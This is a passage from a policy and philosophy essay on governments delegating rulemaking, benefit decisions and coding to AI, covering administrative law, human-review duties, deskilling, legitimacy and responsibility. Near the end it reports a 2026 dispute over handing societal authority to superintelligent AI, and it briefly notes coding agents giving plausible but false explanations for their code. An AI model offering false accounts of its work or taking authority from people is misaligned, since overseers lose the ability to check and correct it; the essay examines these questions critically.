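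Mike Silver, who spent more than twelve years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, thought even the 36 hours implausibly low. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, he recalls helping to write a rule that restricts how lenders pay their loan officers. Seven lawyers and economists worked on it almost full time for over a year, or roughly 10,000 hours or more. A smaller team could repeal the rule, but they would need to know that a much stricter statute would then apply automatically, so a repeal meant to ease the burden on lenders could increase it.

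DOGE's presentation credited the tool with decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. But Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the large number of repeals DOGE had expected by autumn 2025 did not appear. DOGE has since disbanded.

### What officials learn by drafting

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American agency that wants to make, change or repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments, and issue a final rule that gives its reasons and answers the significant comments. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

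Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks that officials do much of their reasoning while they write. In *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025), she argues that officials with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write for them. In a later essay, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she compares officials to judges who discover, while writing an opinion, that their first view of the case doesn't hold up. She thinks that editing an outsider's draft isn't enough, because a busy editor tends to accept its framing.

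Suppose a housing official is drafting a rule that anyone who spends four nights a week at an address belongs to that household. To justify the rule, she has to explain why she chose four nights. While writing the explanation, she may think of a divorced father who sleeps at his children's home four nights a week while their mother works. The rule would count him as part of the mother's household, and the mother could lose the benefit. If Gemini writes the explanation, it may say that four nights are more than half the week. This is true and sounds sensible, so the official has no particular reason to think of the father.

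An official who writes a rule herself and then asks a model such as Gemini whom it might harm could understand the rule better than one who works alone. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026, *Harvard Journal on Legislation*) recommends asking models for counterarguments before they reach a conclusion and showing reviewers the prompts behind each draft.

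Senior officials have always signed rules that other people wrote, and Ascher suggests that agencies supervise AI much as they supervise junior staff. Dooling accepts that a cabinet secretary needn't draft anything, because a rule is the work of the whole agency. But if a junior lawyer drafts the rule, she has at least thought about why it says what it does, and the secretary can ask her. Aida adds that a junior employee told to rebut every critical comment may develop doubts while writing. A model given the same instructions is more likely to follow them.

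No trial seems to have compared officials who write rules with officials who edit AI drafts. The nearest evidence is Balepur and colleagues' programming experiment, in which students who used an agent were worse at saying what pieces of their own code were for. Writing a regulation is a different task, but Dooling's argument implies the same kind of loss.

### What comments and courts can recover

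Public comments can supply facts that the drafters missed. A charity for separated parents might describe the father's case, and the agency would have to respond if the comment was significant. Comments can't reveal why the agency chose four nights if nobody there had a reason, although a critic who asks may force the agency to come up with one.

Public comment works only if someone at the agency understands the comments. Silver worked on a rule about payday loans that drew 1.4 million comments. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 23,000 hours, or thirteen years for one full-time employee. The bureau hired contractors to help process them, and Silver thinks AI could take over the first sorting. DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment, which would come to less than four hours for all 1.4 million. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that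 officials may breach their duty if they depend on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and they think the same could apply to AI summaries.

Courts can catch other faults. A judge could strike down the four-night rule because the agency ignored the charity's comment or contradicted its own evidence when explaining the rule. But somebody has to sue first, and the court mainly examines the agency's published reasons. If those are coherent and fit the evidence, the rule may survive even if nobody at the agency had thought about them. SEJ quotes an AI specialist's objection that people generally can't understand how AI systems reach their conclusions. Judges can't observe how officials think either, so they have long relied on written reasons as evidence that somebody reasoned, but AI makes that evidence much weaker.

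Ascher and Lewis argue that the Act already requires substantial human involvement. Courts make agencies explain the assumptions behind any mathematical model they use, so an agency might have to explain how it prompted an AI system and checked the results. DOGE's plan, which gave a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal, would probably not meet such a requirement. But the argument is largely untested in court. It also works only if people know that an agency used AI, so both Aida and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, want agencies to disclose it.

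### The case for using AI anyway

Reeve Bull, who directed Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management, thinks AI can help officials understand rules that nobody has looked at for years. In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, he describes a pilot programme in which AI compared the state's regulations with the statutes behind them and with other states' rules. It could flag, for example, an agency charging $200 where the law allows $100. A preliminary cost-benefit analysis took about 20 seconds, and a more thorough one took 15 to 20 minutes. Officials still decided what to change, and Bull found that reviewing the AI's work was far faster than doing the analysis from scratch.

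Bull also reports that Virginia cut or simplified more than 35% of its regulatory requirements, saving residents $1.4 billion a year. These figures are weak evidence of AI's effect, because the state had already cut or simplified more than 25% before the pilot began.

Ascher's best examples are easy to check. An official can confirm the $200 fee in a few minutes by reading two documents. It would be much harder for her to check that the AI had found every unlawful fee. Ascher draws the same distinction between checking whether a rule fits one court decision and checking whether it fits all of them. He advises agencies not to use AI where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work, and to produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review.

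Sampling can help with the second kind of question. Suppose the AI reads 10,000 sections and flags 500. Officials could read 200 of the other 9,500 at random. If they found no unlawful fees, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged sections contained one, but the AI could still have missed up to about 140 sections.

AI could also make rules clearer. Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations* (2026) argues that agencies need precise rules now that judges defer to them less, and that experienced lawyers could use AI drafts to spell out more contingencies. Clearer rules are easier for caseworkers and the public to understand, even if AI drafted them. The proposal assumes that agencies still have experienced lawyers, but the Transportation Department has been losing them.

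### European and British duties of human review

European and British law has more to say about decisions on individual people than about how officials write rules. As of December 2026, the main provisions are these:

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations may make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents | Since May 2018 |
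| Article 4 of the EU AI Act | Organisations that supply or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as deciding on public benefits; from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
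| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, but must tell people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention; stricter limits apply to sensitive data | Since February 2026 |

The GDPR's limits on "solely" automated decisions leave a gap. An official who approves 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may just click to approve them. European data protection authorities have said that such token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The British Act addresses the gap directly by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't fully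 define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring comprehension. A high-risk system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

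In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), European Union lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It also softened Article 4, which had required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Lawmakers reasoned in the recitals that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

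The AI Act would also not cover some of the systems that cause problems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A program that only calculates averages, like Robodebt's, probably falls outside this definition. So does a fixed benefits formula written by a coding agent, even if no person has read the code. The GDPR would still cover decisions that either program made about individuals. Drafting regulations is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to understand the four-night rule before an office adopted it.

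### Can people do what the law asks of them?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required that staff be able to override the algorithm or be meaningfully involved. He compared these requirements with research that found people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions, often override the wrong ones, and get little help from explanations.

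Green's second objection is that such policies can do harm. A government that promises human oversight can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily, because the promise reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on a caseworker who had little chance of preventing it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a similar mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's problems just by adding a person. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

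Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the caseworker.

The usual reply is that people fail at oversight when the job is badly designed. Colorado's child welfare teams, for instance, did not simply defer to their risk scores, though they often misunderstood them. Better training and working conditions could help. Green could accept this and still ask how anyone would know whether these changes had worked, since a reviewer may agree with 98% of a system's decisions out of carelessness or because the system is very good.

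### How to test a reviewer

An agency could test its human reviewers by planting errors. Airports already do this with their security staff, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A benefits office could mix cases with known errors into a caseworker's normal workload, and correct the mistakes before any claimant received a decision.

The office would have to count the correct decisions a reviewer overturns as well as the errors she catches. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 30 of these errors but also overturns 40 of the 950 correct decisions. The final results contain 20 + 40 = 60 errors, which is 10 more than without her review. If she had overturned only 10 correct decisions, there would be 30 errors, 20 fewer than without her review. The office might still give some errors more weight than others, since wrongly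 stopping someone's rent money usually does more harm than overpaying them slightly.

If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors in a short test, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so the office should pool results across its staff. It should repeat the test as the system improves, because reviewers may become complacent when real errors are rare. It should also compare the reviewed decisions with those made by the system alone and by people working without it.

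Rule-writers need a different test, because they have to understand the whole rule. An agency could randomly assign some staff to draft a rule themselves and others to edit an AI draft of the same rule. Both groups would then work without AI to decide how the rule applies to twenty unusual cases, including the divorced father's, and explain the reasons for its main thresholds. If the editors did as well as the writers, Dooling's argument would be much weaker.

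These tests are limited because agencies can plant only errors they have thought of. An office that had never considered separated parents, for example, wouldn't include a case about them. Agencies should therefore ask caseworkers, claimants and outside critics to suggest cases. They should also decide in advance what score would make them stop using the system. If an agency would keep using it whatever the score, the test would give the public the same false reassurance that Green warned about.

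## Whether the loss is a moral problem and who is responsible

A benefits office might find that its reviewers miss most of the errors planted to test them, while its software still pays almost everyone correctly. The office could then reasonably ask why it should keep employing people who understand the system.

### Skill as insurance

The usual argument that the loss matters is instrumental. People who understand a system can catch its errors and take over when it fails. Suppose it costs 150,000 a year to keep a few caseworkers able to calculate claims by hand, and a long breakdown would do 5 million more damage without them. Keeping them in practice is worth the money if the chance of such a breakdown is above 3% a year (150,000 ÷ 5,000,000). If better software lowers the chance to 1%, the practice costs three times the 50,000 in damage it can be expected to prevent each year. The instrumental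 argument therefore gets weaker as machines become more reliable, although an office can only guess at the chance of a breakdown it has never had.

Some people also think that skill and understanding are good in themselves. Readers can test whether they agree by comparing two imaginary offices that will always pay the same people the same amounts. The staff in one can explain every payment, while the staff in the other can only read out what is on the screen. Anyone who still thinks the first office is better values understanding for more than its results.

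But even if understanding is good in itself, that doesn't make it wrong to give it up. Playing the piano may also be good in itself, and a pianist who quits wrongs nobody. A critic of the second office has to explain whom it is failing, such as its staff or its claimants.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned with what happens to the people who delegate. Her *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, and that information technology could erode those skills. Its examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Vallor works in virtue ethics, which holds that people's actions and habits shape their character, as she explained in Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*. In this view, new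 technologies matter morally because they change those habits.

The ethicist Brian Patrick Green applies the idea of moral deskilling to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*. He defines it as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and expects it to happen when people delegate such decisions to AI, unless they work to prevent it.

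A caseworker might have to decide whether to recover an overpayment from a man who forgot to report a pay rise in the month his wife died. At first she may be too harsh or too lenient. After a hundred such cases, some arguments with colleagues and a few lost appeals, she notices things she used to overlook. If a model recommends which debts to cancel and she only confirms its advice, she gets much less of this practice. She is still allowed to overrule the model, but she may lack the judgement to know when she should.

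Programmers make small moral decisions too. Someone writing code to handle a missing payslip has to choose whether to stop the payment or continue it until the payslip arrives. If an agent writes the code, the programmer may never consider who would be left short of money.

Practice doesn't always improve people, though. An official who has distrusted claimants for twenty years has mostly practised distrust. Delegation could also leave more time for difficult decisions. If a caseworker spends 1,500 hours a year on 1,000 cases and software takes over the 950 routine ones, she could spend 30 hours on each of the other 50 instead of an average of an hour and a half. Vallor accepts that technology could improve moral skills, but thinks market and cultural forces aren't producing that result. An office may well prefer to employ fewer caseworkers. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she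 adds that automation eventually created new and richer kinds of work in the past, but may no longer do so.

No experiment seems to have measured whether moral judgement declines when people delegate decisions. Such a decline would be hard to measure because people disagree about which judgements are right. Researchers could at least test whether caseworkers who rely on a model notice fewer of the important facts in a file. Until someone does, Vallor's argument rests mainly on an analogy with other skills that fade without practice.

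### Decisions that people cannot follow

Claimants may have a complaint even if the staff's judgement is as good as ever. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decision-making can lose its legitimacy, meaning its right to exercise power over people, when people can't understand it, even if the outcomes are good. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, which can happen without any machine seizing power.

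He models his argument on one by David Estlund about rule by experts. If some people know best which decisions lead to good outcomes, it might seem that they should rule. Estlund objects that a government must justify its power with reasons that the people it governs can understand. Danaher's version has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
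- Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far they can do either.
- This reliance therefore threatens legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each product to whatever space is free, so a kettle might end up next to a novel. The system is efficient, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the computer's directions. Danaher fears that public decision-making will become similarly dependent on computers as governments adopt one useful system after another.

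He thinks a procedure can be wrong even when it produces good outcomes. Treating witnesses cruelly, for example, might lead to more accurate verdicts but would still be unacceptable. He also thinks outcomes matter. Algorithms can find tax evasion that overworked staff miss, and they might be less biased than officials, so the loss of understanding is a drawback to weigh against these benefits. He doubts that human review can remove this drawback, since citizens and judges would need specialists to explain the system to them and would then depend on rule by experts.

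The argument depends on how much people need to understand. Danaher thinks they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to know every detail. Much of existing government may not meet that standard, since few people can follow how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher replies that deferring to experts is a compromise, which we should probably overcome if we can.

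A less demanding view is that incomprehensible decisions are wrong mainly because they prevent people from challenging them effectively. A claimant who can't find out why her benefit stopped can't point out the mistake, and a court can't tell whether the office broke the law. On this view, the office would owe her a specific reason and a real chance to contest it, but not a machine she can understand.

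On this view, unread code is often less troubling than it sounds, because the legitimacy of a decision depends more on whether people can follow the rule than on whether somebody has read the program. A claimant can check her payment against a published formula even if nobody has read the code. She has no such way to check a risk score, even if a programmer has read every line of the code that produces it.

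### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum thought computers should never settle some questions, however well they performed. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which summarises his 1976 book of the same name, describes deciding as a computation that someone can program, and choosing as a product of judgement, which also takes account of things like emotion. For example, lawmakers choose to reduce a benefit once income passes 200, after weighing hardship against cost, and a program can then decide that a claimant gets 450.

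In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum added that computers ought not to make judicial decisions or psychiatric judgements. Their decisions might sometimes be correct, he wrote, but only on bases that "no human being should be willing to accept".

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued instead that we should judge a computer's competence by evidence. He thought a computer that made better decisions than people would very likely reach them in a different way, so an unfamiliar basis is not enough reason to reject them.

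Moor also pointed out that the evidence we need depends on whether there is a clear standard of success. If someone consistently picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain how. But nobody can count a professor's "correct" and "incorrect" grades, so we have to judge the professor by the reasons for those grades.

This supports a narrower version of Weizenbaum's claim. A machine's record can show how often it detects overpayments, but not how many correct payments an office should be willing to stop to prevent one overpayment, because people disagree about what would count as success. A machine can set out the options and argue for one of them, but if officials adopt its answer without weighing the reasons, nobody has made a choice in Weizenbaum's sense.

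### Who answers for a fault that nobody saw

Weizenbaum also warned in 1972 that nobody would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says". Andreas Matthias argued in detail for a similar conclusion in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.

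The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through an operating manual, which describes what the product will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone, and calls this a responsibility gap. He saw the same problem in programs that write programs, because the programmer becomes a "creator" of software whose exact code she doesn't know and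 can't check. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

Suppose a programmer at a benefits office asks an AI agent to speed up the import of employers' records. The new code treats anyone with a blank leaving date as still employed. Most employers fill in the date, so the code passes its tests, and an AI reviewer approves it. No person reads it. Over three months the program stops payments to 300 people who have lost their jobs, and one of them loses her home.

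Under Matthias's reasoning, no one seems to be responsible. The programmer didn't know how the code treated blank dates, the agent's maker couldn't foresee this particular mistake, and the head of the office knew even less. But the faulty line didn't keep changing during use, as the lift in Matthias's example did. Anyone at the office could have read it beforehand, and they didn't know about the fault because the office had decided not to look.

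People who deploy a system without understanding it can be answerable for deploying it. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drive. Matthias allows that a lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he considers this a separate question and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

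How much the office is to blame therefore depends on its alternatives. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Reading every change that affects payments might take 400 hours a year, which would cost 24,000 at 60 an hour. If that lowers the yearly chance of a disaster costing 1 million from 10% to 4%, it prevents 60,000 of expected harm a year, and the office was careless not to do it. If automatic checks have already reduced the chance to 1% and reading would halve it, reading prevents 5,000 of expected harm. Skipping it may then be reasonable, although money is a crude measure of harms such as losing one's home.

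Most of the blame should go to whoever set the policy. A programmer whose manager expects ten changes a day can't read them all carefully, and blaming her would be the kind of injustice Matthias wanted to avoid. The agent's maker may share the blame if it advertised the agent as needing no review.

If nobody was careless, some of Matthias's responsibility gap remains. He notes that societies share the cost of faultless accidents, for instance through taxes and insurance, and the office could compensate the woman in the same way. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person can accept blame for a machine in advance, so the office could name someone to do this before each release.

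But compensation and a volunteer don't give the woman an explanation. The head of the office can explain why nobody read the code and, once someone has investigated, how a blank date stopped the payments. She can't say what reason anyone had for treating blank dates that way, because perhaps nobody had one. At a minimum, the office needs someone who can find out what happened and put it right.

### The case for depending on others

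People have always relied on what other people know. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to share an expert's belief without knowing the expert's reasons for it, if you have good reason to think the expert has good ones. Insisting on working everything out for yourself would often leave you with worse beliefs. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment that no one person could have done.

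The division of labour also lets people give up skills without regret. Few drivers wish they could shoe a horse, and anyone who needs a horse shod can hire someone who still knows how.

AI also lets people make software they couldn't make before. A caseworker who has never programmed might ask an agent for a small tool that checks whether her office's letters quote the right amounts. Previously, she would have had to wait for a contractor. She hasn't lost programming skill, because she had none, and she now has more control over her own work.

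Her responsibilities grow if her colleagues start using the tool to calculate payments. Claimants then bear the risk of its mistakes without having agreed to it, so she should find someone who can check the tool properly.

Hardwig's argument works best when somebody has the reasons that everyone else relies on. The physicists could ask one another how they had obtained a number. If an agent writes code that nobody reads, there may be no person who has those reasons, and people have to rely on the machine itself.

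### Trusting a machine and trusting an expert

Moor thought we could judge people and computers by the same two kinds of evidence, their record and their reasons. He described MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. A doctor who knew that record could decide how far to trust the program, much as she would with a colleague.

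Coding agents fit this comparison less well. A surgeon's last 500 operations are a good guide to the next one, but an agent's maker may replace the underlying model within months, and the new model has no record at the office. An agent may also give a plausible but false reason for a line of code, such as attributing the shop's threshold of 166 to a bank's identity check, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used. Unlike a doctor who gives reckless advice, an agent has no licence or anything comparable to lose. Its maker does have a reputation to protect, so trusting an agent partly means trusting that company.

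Agents are easier to test, however, because an office can first try a new model on old claims. Well-founded trust in an agent is therefore more like trust in a medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they could see its effects. This kind of trust is reasonable where people can check the results, but it is a poor basis for accepting a machine's decisions about which claimants deserve leniency.

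### When it becomes too expensive to go back

Moor warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". An office may be able to take that control back after delegating one task, but not after delegating twenty, even if each decision to delegate was sensible.

Suppose the office saves 50,000 a year for each task it hands to an agent. Taking tasks back would cost 20,000 each for retraining, plus 10,000 for every pair of them, because staff would have to relearn how the two fit together. Taking back k tasks together therefore costs 20,000k + 10,000 × k(k − 1)/2. The office has 500,000 in reserve for emergencies.

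| Tasks delegated | Saved each year | Cost of taking them all back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 400,000 | 440,000 |
| 9 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 2,300,000 |

After the ninth task, the office can no longer afford to withdraw completely. The manager who approves that task sees a saving of 50,000 a year and may never calculate the total. If the agent's maker later doubles its price, the office will probably have to pay. Danaher thinks the threat to legitimacy can "sneak up on us" in this way, and that it may be very hard to require comprehensible systems once opaque ones dominate.

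Being unable to go back isn't necessarily bad. Modern cities can't do without electricity, and hardly anyone wants them to. The office might also have accepted its dependence if it had known from the start about all twenty tasks and how hard it would be to stop using the system. The problem is that nobody made that choice, because the dependence built up through twenty smaller decisions. Matthias concluded that "we cannot do without such systems", but that may be partly because of earlier decisions to rely on them. Weizenbaum called such a sense of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

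An office could guard against this by estimating the total cost of withdrawal before delegating each new task. It could also keep that cost down, for example by training staff in the tasks that many other tasks depend on.

### A public dispute in November 2026

AI company leaders recently argued about much larger delegations. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI becomes clearly better than people at tasks like averting disasters, insisting on human control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society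 to AI".

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Danaher's view that good outcomes aren't enough. Castro notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has taken a similar position, so the companies may disagree less than the dispute suggests. They are also commercial rivals, and Amodei accused the others of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

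Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei distinguished handing over government from automating particular tasks, such as "writing software end-to-end". He thinks automating such tasks is often desirable. The distinction is useful, but writing software for a public office can involve both. An agent that writes a benefits program from start to finish may make a small government decision about what happens to people whose leaving date is blank.

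### What the moral argument requires

To show that an organisation acts wrongly by letting skill or understanding disappear, a critic has to establish four things about the particular system:

- People will lack an ability that neither machines nor outside experts can supply when it is needed.
- This will harm someone, or deny someone a thing they have a right to, such as a reason or a fair appeal.
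- Keeping the ability would cost less than losing it, including any benefits of automation that the organisation would have to give up.
- Someone had the power to keep it and could reasonably have known that it was disappearing.

The argument probably fails for the shop's retry code, because a customer who receives extra toasters can return them, and one who receives none can get a refund and buy elsewhere. The argument is much stronger for the benefits office, because claimants can't take their claims to a competitor and may lose their homes while they wait for a correction.

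The value of keeping people who understand an office's software is the hardest part to judge. Managers know what the office pays each year to keep them, but may find out how useful they were only after they have gone.
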